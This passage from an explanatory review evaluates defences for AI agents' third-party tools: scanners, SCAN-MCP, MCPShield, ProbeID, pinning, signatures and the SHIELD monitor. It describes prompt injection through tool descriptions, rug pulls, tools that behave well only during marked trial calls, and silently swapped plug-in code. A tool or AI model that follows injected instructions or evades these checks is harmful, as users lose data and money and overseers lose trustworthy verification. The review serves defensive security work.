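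The false alarms had a similar cause. One detector blocked a skill that makes phone calls for its user because the skill sent a secret key over the internet. The skill was sending the key back to the company that had issued it, which is how such services normally identify their customers, but the detector did not take the skill's purpose into account.

Verdicts also changed when the researchers repeated a scan. In three runs on skills from Liu and colleagues' set of 157, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts for 64 per cent of the skills, SkillSpector for 57 per cent and skill-vetter for 33 per cent. A skill that passes a registry's scan might therefore be blocked if the registry ran the same detector again.

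### Harm that appears only when tools combine

Most of these checks look at one skill at a time, but an agent uses many tools together. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) built SCAN-MCP to look for harm from combinations of tools on the same MCP server.

One server let an agent control a web browser, with separate tools for opening a page, clicking a button and uploading a file. Each tool works as described and would pass a trial. But used in that order, they could send a private file from the user's computer to a stranger's website. The server's maintainers first told the researchers that this was outside the project's security scope. About two weeks later, they fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles files.

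SCAN-MCP reads the code behind each tool and uses a language model to identify what the tool takes in and what it can affect. It then looks for pairs in which one tool could supply something the other needs, such as a saved file, and links these pairs into chains of up to four tools. For each suspicious chain, it proposes a series of calls and predicts the harm they would do.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws across 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, and 8,422 of those reports involved more than one tool. Most of the reports are unconfirmed, so they don't establish how common the flaws are. The evidence is better for 100 of the servers, where the researchers tested every report in a sandbox. They reproduced the predicted harm for 105 of 130 reports about single tools and 19 of 20 about chains of tools.

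The researchers also ran the last tool in each of those 19 chains by itself, from the same clean state and with several kinds of input. The harm never occurred. A tester who probed only that tool would have correctly found it harmless under those conditions, but the agent using it would still have been at risk. Three existing scanners that examine one tool at a time reported none of the chains, while a language model given the raw code found 6.

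Trying every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. A server with 10 tools has 5,850 possible sequences of two, three or four different tools, and one with 22 has about 185,000, even without varying the inputs. SCAN-MCP can narrow these down because it reads the code, while a black-box tester has to guess from the descriptions which tools might affect one another.

The study assumes that the servers are honest and that an outsider exploits flaws in them, so it doesn't measure how often malicious authors split an attack across several tools. It also covers only tools on the same server. An agent may combine a file reader from one author with an email tool from another, and a marketplace that tests each tool separately never runs the two together.

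## What happens when agents probe tools themselves?

A marketplace checks a tool before anyone installs it, but an agent can also check the tool itself just before using it. Two systems published in 2026 do this. MCPShield makes a few trial calls and has a language model judge whether the results fit the tool's description. ProbeID compares the tool's replies with replies recorded earlier from a trusted copy.

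### Trial calls judged by a language model

When an agent encounters a new MCP server, MCPShield gives a language model each tool's name, description and input schema, and the model makes up arguments for trial calls, four per tool by default. For example, it might call a currency converter to change 250 dollars into pounds.

The model then judges each result separately. It should answer "deny" if the reply contains instructions aimed at the agent or doesn't fit the tool's description. MCPShield combines these verdicts into one score for the server:

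deny score = trial calls denied ÷ all trial calls

By default, MCPShield rejects the server if the score is above one half. Otherwise, the model looks at all the descriptions and results together and decides whether to trust the server. This last step matters because the score averages over every tool. If a server has nine tools that work as described and one that steals passwords, the model could deny all four of that tool's results and the score would still be only 4 out of 40.

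MCPShield keeps monitoring a server that passes. It runs each call in a guarded environment that blocks access to files and internet addresses outside a permitted list, and a model reviews what the tool did. After five calls it has a baseline. Every three calls after that, the model compares recent behaviour with the baseline and scores the change from 1 to 5. The model has instructions not to treat change alone as malicious, and to reserve high scores for behaviour that contradicts the description or has risky side effects.

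Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield on 76 malicious servers from six collections, using six language models. It raised the average defence rate, the share of malicious servers that failed to do their harm, from 10.05 per cent for unprotected agents to 95.30 per cent.

### What the trial stage caught

Those 95 per cent include servers that MCPShield stopped only once they were in use. The stage before use alone stopped about 73 per cent, averaged the same way over collections and models. This stage did much worse on rug pulls than on anything else.

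| Collection | Malicious servers | Stopped before use (average) | Range across the six models | Stopped later (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyBench | 18 | 90% | 80–100% | 3% |
| DemonAgent | 10 | 88% | 28–100% | 7% |
| MCPSecBench | 12 | 86% | 62–100% | 10% |
| MCP-Artifact | 10 | 84% | 70–100% | 14% |
| Adaptive Attack | 10 | 66% | 38–100% | 34% |
| Rug Pull Attack | 16 | 25% | 2.43–55% | 65% |

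The high figures don't come from the trial calls alone, because the model also reads the tool descriptions at this stage, and many of these servers have malicious descriptions. For example, one server's weather tool has a description that includes an instruction to shift the temperatures the agent reports. A model could reject that server without calling it. Zhou and colleagues don't measure how many servers the model would have rejected from the descriptions alone.

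In the rug-pull collection, a server offers harmless tools at first and switches to malicious ones after several successful calls, for instance at a random point between the fifth and the fifteenth. MCPShield made only two trial calls per tool in this test, so it would often have finished before the switch. Surprisingly, the stage before use still stopped as many as 55 per cent of these servers with one model, GPT-4o-mini. The paper doesn't explain what evidence led to those blocks.

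MCPShield may have rejected some of the rug-pull servers by luck, as false alarms. With the model Qwen3, it rejected 23.75 per cent of the rug-pull servers before use, but it also rejected 29.41 per cent of honest servers. With Kimi-K2, the figures were 2.43 and 3.53 per cent. If the honest servers were also rejected before use, the trial did not help either model tell a future rug pull from an honest server.

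On average, agents wrongly rejected between 2.35 per cent of honest servers, with GPT-4o-mini, and 29.41 per cent, with Qwen3. Zhou and colleagues call such rates low, which is fair for three of the six models, but the other three rejected 12 per cent or more. The estimates are also rough. Most of the percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that the researchers used only about 17 honest servers.

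A judge can reject a benign tool because its description is wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines servers whose code doesn't match their descriptions, including tools with undeclared side effects. Its checker asks a language model whether the description fits the code and separately tells it to look for a mismatch, because the wording can sway the answer. MCPShield asks its model each question in only one form.

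### When the tool can recognise a trial

MCPShield marks its trial calls as trials. A legitimate payment tool could use the mark to avoid moving real money, but a malicious tool could use it to behave well only during the trial, as Volkswagen's software did when it detected an emissions test. One of the malicious servers that Zhou and colleagues used tampers with files and contacts outside addresses only in calls without the mark.

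That server belongs to the Adaptive Attack collection, whose tools also add text to their replies to influence the model that judges them. The stage before use stopped only 38 per cent of these servers with GPT-4o-mini and 50 per cent with DeepSeek V3.2. The guarded environment then stopped the rest, because it could monitor what the tools did as well as what they returned.

This protection depends on running the server on the user's own machine, as Zhou and colleagues did throughout. They mostly leave remote servers, and attackers who adapt to the defence, to future work. On a remote server, MCPShield could still make trial calls and compare later replies with earlier ones, but it couldn't watch the program or block its side effects. The guarded environment stopped about half of the rug pulls in the test, so the defence rate would probably be much lower for rug pulls on remote servers.

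### Comparing replies with a trusted record

ProbeID is narrower in scope, because it checks only whether a tool behaves like one that someone already trusts. It uses a stored record of the trusted tool's replies to probes, with up to 512 probes in the main experiments. For each check, ProbeID draws probes from this record and sends them to the tool being checked, so the trusted tool no longer has to be available.

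For each probe, ProbeID calculates a distance from 0 to 1. If a reply has several fields, the distance is roughly the share of fields that differ. Suppose a currency converter with a fixed table of rates returns four fields: the amount, the two currencies and the result. An impostor that gets only the result wrong has a distance of 1/4 on that probe. If it makes this mistake only when converting to yen, and a tenth of the probes are yen conversions, its average distance is 0.025.

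The right tool may also have a distance above zero, because some tools give slightly different replies each time. The important quantity is the margin γ, which is how much farther, on average, the closest wrong tool is from the record than the right tool is. If the real converter always gives the same reply to the same request, the margin in this example is 0.025.

ProbeID picks the candidate it measures as closest to the record, but abstains if that candidate is still too far away or if the two nearest candidates are too close to tell apart. Often there is only one candidate, such as a server that someone may have replaced under the same name. ProbeID then checks only whether the tool's distance from the record is small enough to accept it.

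### How many probes this takes

Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest candidate is the right one with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of probes *m* satisfies

*m* > (2/γ²) ln(2(*n* + *k*)/δ)

*n* is the number of original tools and *k* the number of impostors, so there are at most *n* + *k* candidates. The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, which bounds the chance that an average over *m* independent probes, each between 0 and 1, misses its true value by ε or more. The bound is 2*e*^(−2*m*ε²). The chance that this happens to at least one candidate is at most *n* + *k* times this bound. If every measured distance is within γ/2 of its true value, the right tool must still be the nearest. Setting ε to γ/2 and requiring the total chance of a miss to be below δ gives the formula.

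The table shows the number of probes for δ = 0.05.

| Margin γ | Probes with 10 candidates | Probes with 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 530 |
| 0.1 | 1,199 | 2,120 |
| 0.02 | 29,958 | 52,984 |

The number of probes needed less than doubles when there are a hundred times as many candidates, but it grows a hundredfold when the margin is ten times smaller. Each candidate has to answer every probe. For the impostor that gets yen wrong, which has a margin of 0.025, the formula gives about 19,200 probes.

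The formula is conservative because it allows for tools whose replies vary. If the real converter always gives the same reply to the same probe, a single mismatch exposes the impostor. The chance that *m* probes include at least one in yen is 1 − 0.9^*m*, which passes 95 per cent at 29 probes. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with two real programs that write data in JSON, a common text format. When the programs disagreed on about 30 per cent of probes, eight probes identified the right one in 95 of 100 trials.

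The guarantee holds only if the right tool is among the candidates, the probes are independent random draws, and some probes can reveal the difference. ProbeID may also need more probes to give an answer. With ten candidates and a margin of 0.2, it needs about 1,200 probes, four times the number in the table, to guarantee that it picks the right tool instead of abstaining.

When ProbeID can abstain, δ limits the share of all cases in which it answers wrongly, not the share of its answers that are wrong. If ProbeID answered in only a tenth of cases, a δ of 0.05 would allow half of those answers to be wrong.

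### An easy test and a harder one

Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on recorded replies from real web services. They made impostors that kept a tool's description but changed the values in its replies or dropped a field. With 2 to 64 impostors and at most 12 probes, ProbeID picked the right tool 95.6 per cent of the time. Whenever it picked the wrong tool, an impostor had matched the record on every available probe. Choosing by description was no better than guessing, since the descriptions were identical.

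This test was fairly easy, though. On a larger set with four impostors, ProbeID scored 95.2 per cent, but simply checking whether the replies were identical did equally well. A method that used only the type and length of each reply scored 92.7 per cent.

A language model could also compare the replies. Chen and colleagues gave the recorded replies and the candidates' replies to a model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 95.0 per cent with eight impostors, almost the same as ProbeID. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 84.4 per cent. The record therefore seems to matter more than the method of comparison, provided the model is good enough. MCPShield's judge has no recorded replies to compare against.

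The harder test put ProbeID inside an agent, which carried out 16 tasks using servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced these servers with altered copies that had the same names and descriptions. They then repeated each call on the original server to see whether the agent had received a wrong value.

| Altered servers | Calls with wrong values | Tasks affected | Calls refused |
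|---|---|---|---|
| Without ProbeID | 93 of 1,476 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| With ProbeID | 20 of 1,159 | 9 of 16 | 102 |

ProbeID refused none of the original tools. The agent's task-completion score was perfect whether or not the servers were altered, so it would not have revealed the wrong values. The same model ran the agent and judged the tasks.

All 20 remaining wrong values came from the two tools, mentioned in the first section, that matched the record on every probe. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent stored earlier. The probes used invented names that matched no stored matrix, so the original and the altered copy both returned a message that there was no such matrix. The other converts a batch of measurements at once. Its input schema was so awkward that the generator produced only seven different probes, none of which used a kind of conversion that the researchers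 had changed.

Storing a matrix and then requesting its determinant, as in stateful property-based testing, could have triggered the first fault. Testing the batch converter required a better generator of test inputs.

The checks required many extra calls. With the original servers, ProbeID made 135,111 probe calls while the agent made 1,417 calls of its own, or about 95 probes per agent call. Recording the trusted replies took another 76,174 calls. Chen and colleagues later got similar protection with 32 probes per check by checking only whether each reply matched the record exactly. This version left 22 wrong values and 8 affected tasks, and used about a fifteenth as many probes as the original method. They chose that setting after seeing the earlier results, so it may do less well elsewhere.

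### Small changes and changing answers

ProbeID can pass a tool even when some probes receive altered replies. In a further study of 38 tools, the researchers altered the replies to one input in twenty. Of the 22 tools that ran locally and had enough different inputs, 14 still passed after 512 probes. On average, about 26 of those probes would have received an altered reply. But ProbeID treats an average distance of up to about 0.06 as possible sampling error, and altering one reply in twenty can't raise the average above 0.05.

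Chen and colleagues then tried a stricter rule that refuses a tool if its average distance over the whole collection is any higher than the trusted tool's. This caught the changes that affected one input in twenty. It also refused every harmless update they tested that changed a tool's answers, such as one that added a field to the replies. Someone would have to approve each such update and record a new set of replies.

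Tools that report live information are a bigger problem. One weather tool's answers varied so much that ProbeID's original rule accepted a replacement with every answer altered. A currency converter that fetches live rates would pose a similar problem. If its recorded reply was 92 euros for 100 dollars, a correct answer of 93 the next day would count as a mismatch. Ignoring the amount would prevent this mismatch, but then ProbeID couldn't detect a wrong amount.

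Real tools change their answers too, as 7 of 59 did in the eleven-week census from the first section. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven:

- Three were weather tools whose information had changed.
- One recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its distance from the record was 0.10 after a day and 0.54 after 22 days, and it reached the maximum of 1 by day 55.
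- Three changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. The servers rely on a separate library to check inputs, and the fixed version numbers didn't cover that library. The wording of the error messages changed.

A check for identical replies, using up to 32 probes, would have refused only three of the seven tools. Of the four it would have accepted, three had only one recorded probe, and ProbeID's rule never refuses a tool over a single mismatch. The fourth tool's replies already varied too much when the researchers first recorded them.

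Of the 35 tools in the census that gave the same replies each time at the start, ten answered every probe with an error. Their apparent stability is also weak evidence, because it is hard to tell from a repeated error message whether a tool's real work has changed.

### A sound judge or a trusted record

MCPShield can check a tool that nobody has seen before, but its verdict depends on the model's judgment, and the model can miss small errors like the converter's half-per-cent cut.

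ProbeID requires a record from a trustworthy tool, but not the right answer. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that learns from a server's own early replies, so it needs no outside record. The defence lowered the average attack success rate from 69.5 to 42.7 per cent.

If the tester sees only a tool's replies, neither system can detect a side effect that doesn't change those replies, such as postmark-mcp's blind copies. MCPShield's guarded environment might also have allowed these copies, because they went out through Postmark's service, which the tool had to contact.

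Chen and colleagues also found that a fixed set of probes never exposed an impostor that gave the right replies to that set. Keeping the choice of probes secret helps. If an impostor copies the original on 90 per cent of inputs and doesn't know which probes are coming, 16 random probes will expose it about four times in five. But the operator of a remote tool sees every probe that arrives and could eventually learn the collection they are drawn from. In the agent experiment, ProbeID used the whole collection for every check. Chen and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who watches and adapts.

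Because probes are real calls, Chen and colleagues probed only tools that just read information or tools running in sandboxes they could reset. Resetting matters even for harmless tools. When they probed a counter that adds one on each call, the original counter failed to match its own record because the count had increased. Starting a fresh copy for each check fixed this, but the user of a remote tool usually can't do that.

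An agent could combine the two methods by having a model judge a new tool at first and using a recording of the tool's replies as the reference after that. Any mistake the model made would carry over into the recording.

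## How long does a passed check stay valid?

A recording of a tool's replies, a clean trial or a scanner's verdict describes the tool as it was on the day of the check. How soon the check goes out of date depends partly on how often tools change, and three sets of measurements from 2026 give a rough estimate of how often they do.

### How often tools change

Two studies use the official MCP registry, a public list where developers publish their servers. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers. Of those, 8,900 had published more than one version, for a total of 37,160 updates. About 51 per cent of the 8,900 had changed their description, their software packages or the internet address where they run. About 41 per cent had made at least one change that Kraishan calls silent, meaning that the description or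 address changed while every identifier stayed the same. In 370 cases, a server kept its name but moved to a different host.

The 51 per cent figure is less dramatic than it sounds. About nine in ten of the servers that changed silently had rewritten their description, which this registry limits to 100 characters. The figure also covers only servers with more than one version. Across all servers in the registry, about 21 per cent had changed.

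That roughly matches the other study of the registry, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), which tracked entries for 89 days from the end of April and found that 75 per cent never changed. Within any 30 days, about 11.9 per cent of entries changed in some way, and 3.3 per cent changed their description.

It is easy to overestimate such figures. On a typical day, 1.465 per cent of entries changed. If each change hit a server at random, the share changed after 30 days would be

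1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 35.8%

This is three times the measured share, because the same few servers change repeatedly. The busiest 5 per cent made 61 per cent of the changes. New servers also change more than old ones, so a check on a week-old server is likely to go out of date sooner than a check on one that is months old.

Neither study had data on the tools themselves. The registry describes each server as a whole, while an agent gets each tool's description and input schema directly from the server. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. A server could replace all its tools without changing its registry entry, and Bharti would still have counted it among the 75 per cent.

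For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers and compared each server's first tools with its latest ones. Developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and dropped another 22.1 per cent. These figures cover an average of 18 versions per server rather than a fixed period, so they don't give a yearly rate. The researchers also tested a separate group of remote servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 per cent in the first week to 52.0 per cent in the twelfth.

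### Why an alarm is hard to interpret

Nearly all of this change is probably harmless. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves to a new host were routine, but points out that neither the registry nor a user's application can tell a routine move from a takeover. If, for example, four of the 370 were takeovers, blocking every server that moved would stop those four but also block 366 legitimate servers.

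A single user has the same problem. If an agent uses twenty servers from the registry, two or three of their entries will change in a typical month. If the application requires the user to approve each change, most of the approvals will be for corrected spelling and new features. After a year of these, the user may well approve a malicious change without reading it.

Some alarms come from the tester's set-up rather than the tool. In the ProbeID census, Chen and colleagues found that ten tools no longer matched their records after 69 days, but the researchers' own set-up caused three of the mismatches. One of those three tools lists the folders it may open, and its reply changed because something on the researchers' computer had changed.

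The pattern of changes over time can help identify their cause. Chen and colleagues note that replaced software tends to show up as a single lasting jump, while a live service may fluctuate or move steadily further from the record. But an honest update and a malicious one can both produce a single jump.

A user can't ignore changes that aren't malicious, because they can still break an agent's work. *MCPEvol-Bench* used a language model to alter servers in ways that imitate ordinary updates. On the altered servers, GPT-5.4's task performance fell by 13.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4 per cent.

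### Which later changes a follow-up check can reveal

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several defences against rug pulls, including pinning versions, fingerprinting tool definitions and monitoring behaviour. A tester can also repeat the original probes. The table applies when probing and monitoring reveal only a tool's replies.

| Later change | Pinned version | Pinned definition | Repeated probes | Monitoring in use |
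|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of an installed package | Keeps it out | Only if the definition changes | If a probe's reply changes | If the agent's replies change enough |
| New code on a remote server, same definition | No | No | If a probe's reply changes | If the agent's replies change enough |
| Rewritten tool description | Only if it takes a new version | Yes | No | No |
| Trigger date arrives, same code | No | No | If a probe's reply changes afterwards | If the agent's replies change enough |
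| Data copied elsewhere, same replies | Only if it takes a new version | No | No | No |

### Pinning a version

A version pin makes the user's software keep installing the same version of a package. A user who had pinned one of postmark-mcp's fifteen good versions would never have received the line of code that copied emails. The user would also have missed any later fixes, so someone still has to decide when to update the pin and has to check the new version.

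Version numbers are only labels, so it is safer to pin a tool by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the code that changes if the code does. Kraishan recommends that applications store the hash of each package and the host of each remote server at first use, and tell the user if either changes.

Even then, the pin covers only what somebody fingerprinted. For example, the pins in Chen and colleagues' census left out a library, and three tools changed their replies. And a pin on a locally installed currency converter doesn't cover the exchange-rate service the converter calls.

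The user's software must also check that it received the code it requested. Coding agents install plug-ins from marketplaces, which can pin each plug-in to the exact snapshot of code they reviewed. AIR, the firm behind the Stitch test skill, reported in *Plugin4Shell* (17 September 2026) that four widely used agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the pinned snapshot but never verified what arrived. Somebody who controlled a plug-in's repository could make the request lead to different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

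So a tester could have spent a week probing the right snapshot while users ran something else. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, adds that Claude Code and Codex updated plug-ins automatically by default. The switch could therefore reach people who had installed a good plug-in long before, even if they did nothing.

To fix this, the agent only has to compare the code it has installed with the pin and stop if they differ (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR has a commercial interest in the finding, since it runs its own marketplace and used the report to say that its customers were safe, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support it. AIR also argues that no marketplace could have fully solved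 the problem, because the agent turns the pin into installed code.

Red Hat (2026) warns that updates to Claude Code plug-ins can come without a fixed version or fingerprint, in which case a user who reruns the installation gets whatever code is in the repository's main branch at the time.

### Fingerprints and signatures for definitions

Definition pinning applies the same idea to what the agent reads about a tool. When the user approves a tool, the application stores a fingerprint of its name, description and input schema. It later requests the definition again, recalculates the fingerprint and raises an alarm if it has changed. This would have caught Deadbugz if the application had requested the descriptions again after the third call.

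Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures. The provider signs each definition, and the user's application checks the signature. It then compares the definition with the one the user approved:

- If the version number is new, the application asks the user to approve the tool again.
- If the number is the same but the fingerprint has changed, the application records possible tampering and also asks again.
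- If the number is older than the approved one, the application warns the user or blocks the tool, depending on its settings.

The signature makes it hard to impersonate a provider. The developer of postmark-mcp couldn't have signed a definition as Postmark, but that would have protected only users whose software expected Postmark's signature. A signature doesn't show that the provider is honest, because a dishonest provider can sign too.

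ETDI is weaker against changes to the code behind a definition. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, the provider of a wallpaper tool changes the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents and uploads financial files. The tool keeps its name and version number. If its definition also stays the same, the fingerprint still matches and the user gets no warning.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a fingerprint of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the requests the underlying service accepts. This catches a change in the contract. But the converter's contract might specify only that it takes an amount and two currency codes and returns a number. The converter could then start sending a copy of each request to a stranger without violating the contract.

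The paper lists several costs, including slower calls, the work of managing keys, and repeated requests for approval. It doesn't measure any of them.

A scanner can also use fingerprints to decide when to check a description again. Bharti runs a scanner that judges registry descriptions, and compared its stored verdicts with the current registry. Of 18,543 verdicts, 747 (about 4 per cent) referred to a description that was no longer in the registry. Developers had rewritten about half of these descriptions after the scanner judged them. The other half were already out of date when judged, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry.

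Keeping such verdicts current takes fairly little work. Bharti found that about 39 descriptions changed each day in a registry of 19,000 entries, and a scanner could recheck only those by watching for changed fingerprints. Rechecking every entry once a week would take about 2,700 checks a day. Concentrating on servers that have changed before works badly. Among servers already listed when they were ranked by past changes, the top 5 per cent included only about a fifth of those whose descriptions changed next. About half of all description changes came from servers that joined after the ranking. These figures apply to the registry's short descriptions, and none of these studies measured how often a scanner would need to recheck live tool definitions.

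### Probing again

Repeated probing can reveal new code on a remote server, which neither kind of pin covers. How quickly it does so depends on the time between rounds and on how likely a round is to catch the change. Suppose a tester probes every *T* days, the tool changes at a random moment, and each round has a chance *c* of catching the change. The first round comes *T*/2 days after the change on average, and the tester needs 1/*c* rounds on average, so the average delay is

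*T*/2 + *T*(1/*c* − 1) = *T*(1/*c* − 1/2)

If weekly rounds of probing always catch a change in the tool's behaviour, the average delay before detection is three and a half days. An agent that calls the tool 100 times a day would make about 350 calls in that time. If each round has a 20 per cent chance of catching the change, the average delay is about a month.

The formula assumes that every round uses fresh probes. If the tester sends the same probes each week and the tool always answers them correctly, the later rounds add nothing.

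Shorter delays between checks require more calls. A tester who sends 32 probes a week makes 1,664 calls a year for each tool, and one who sends 32 a day makes 11,680. The extra calls may be trivial for a free converter but not for a service that charges for each request.

Probing a tool repeatedly is a good way to notice that it has stopped working. Weekly tests in *MCPEvol-Bench* showed that about a fifth of the remote servers they covered had done so. But if a tool contains a time bomb, the agent may use it after the trigger date and before the next probe.

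### Monitoring replies in use

A monitor avoids the delay between rounds because it examines the replies the agent receives. TrustShiftProbe, the August 2026 study by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, tested its defence, a monitor called SHIELD, against servers that behave honestly at first and start altering their replies after a certain number of calls.

Once SHIELD has learned from the honest replies, it applies three layers of checks:

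- A quick scan looks for missing content, such as an empty reply from a tool that used to return data.
- A statistical check looks for added or removed fields, unusual numbers of records, and values far outside the earlier range.
- A language model compares the reply with an earlier one and judges whether it is plausible.

If a flag is serious enough, SHIELD blocks the reply and gives the agent an error message instead. The first two layers, which the main results rely on, take only milliseconds. The third needs a language model call for each reply it examines.

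The researchers ran six models on 360 tasks, with nine kinds of attack on tools for finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. Average attack success fell from 69.5 to 42.7 per cent. In finance it fell from 73.8 to 28.9 per cent, but for code repositories it fell only from 70.0 to 64.7 per cent, perhaps because those tools give long replies that vary so much that a change is hard to notice.

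SHIELD did best when the attack left visible traces. Attacks that reversed the meaning of a reply, for example by changing "in stock" to "out of stock", succeeded 88 per cent of the time without SHIELD and 38 per cent with it. When a server returned real data about the wrong company or place, which looks normal because the data is genuine, the success rate fell only from 91 to 74 per cent.

A range learned from earlier replies can be a weak test when the requests vary, as with the currency converter. If an agent always converts 100 dollars and gets about 92 euros, a reply of 29 euros will stand out. But if it has converted amounts from 5 to 5,000 dollars, a reply of 29 euros for 100 dollars is well within the range of earlier replies, so the statistical check won't flag it.

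SHIELD also raised false alarms on 7.7 per cent of honest calls. If false alarms were independent, an agent that made ten calls to an honest tool would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one. They probably cluster on certain tools, in which case the typical agent would be less likely to get one, but some agents would get many more.

The SHIELD monitor depends on the tool behaving well at first. If a tool misbehaves from its first call, SHIELD learns to treat that behaviour as normal, and a tool that changes slowly enough may never move far from what SHIELD has learned. Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested only tasks that mainly retrieve information, where misbehaviour caught late does less damage than it would after a payment.

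The later stage of MCPShield, by Zhou and colleagues, looks for particular warning signs as well as for change. These signs include a connection to a new internet address, a burst of errors and a request for a secret key. This approach may produce fewer pointless alarms, but some of the signs are visible only when the server runs on the user's own machine.

### Detecting a failure without being able to prevent it

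Denial-of-service attacks, in which the server starts to withhold its service, succeeded in nearly every session with or without SHIELD. For example, the converter might work for ten calls and then return empty replies. If the nine kinds of attack were equally common among the sessions that counted, denial of service would account for about a quarter of the 42.7 per cent success rate that remained with SHIELD.

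Rostamzadeh and colleagues distinguish between detecting such an attack and preventing it. SHIELD can detect that a tool has stopped returning data, but it can't supply the missing exchange rate, because the server never sent it. If the server sends a false reply instead, blocking that reply at least keeps the agent from using it.

They argue that this limit applies to any monitor with only one server and no trusted source of answers. To finish the task, the agent needs a second converter or another source for the rate. Detection is still useful because it lets the agent stop quickly and report which server failed, when it may otherwise keep retrying the broken tool and run up costs.

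### Limiting what a tool can do

Probes and monitors try to establish whether a tool will misbehave. Permission limits reduce the damage if it does. If *p* is the chance that a tool misbehaves and *H* is the worst harm its permissions allow, then

expected harm ≤ *p* × *H*

If a payment tool can spend no more than 50 dollars a day, it can steal at most 50 dollars a day, whether *p* is 1 per cent or 100 per cent. The user doesn't need to know *p* or guess what might trigger a theft. The limit also stays in force when the developer releases a new version or a trigger date arrives, so long as the tool can't change it.

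Many agent tools have no such limits. According to AIR, plug-ins for coding agents by default inherit the permissions of the person who runs the agent. A plug-in that formats text can read the same files and reach the same company systems as its user.

Bhatt and colleagues propose checking each call against a written policy. A separate program would consider which tool is making the call, what action it requests, which file or address is involved, and circumstances such as the time and the user's stated purpose. A policy could also restrict the order in which tools call one another, which might block some of the harmful chains that SCAN-MCP found. Each check slows the call, and somebody has to write the policies and make sure no tool can bypass them. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how much slower calls become or how often a policy would block legitimate work.

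Permission limits don't make a tool's answers correct. The limits control access and not content, as Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out, so a converter that can reach only its rate provider can still return 29 euros for 100 dollars. They also don't stop a tool from abusing access it needs, as postmark-mcp did with its mail service. Blocking its blind copies would have required a narrower rule, such as allowing mail only to recipients the user chose.

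The user of a remote tool can control which data the agent sends, but not what the operator does with it. A currency converter, for example, needs only an amount and two currencies. If the agent sends nothing else, a dishonest operator learns that somebody wanted to convert 100 dollars into euros, but not who it was or that the money was for a hotel bill.
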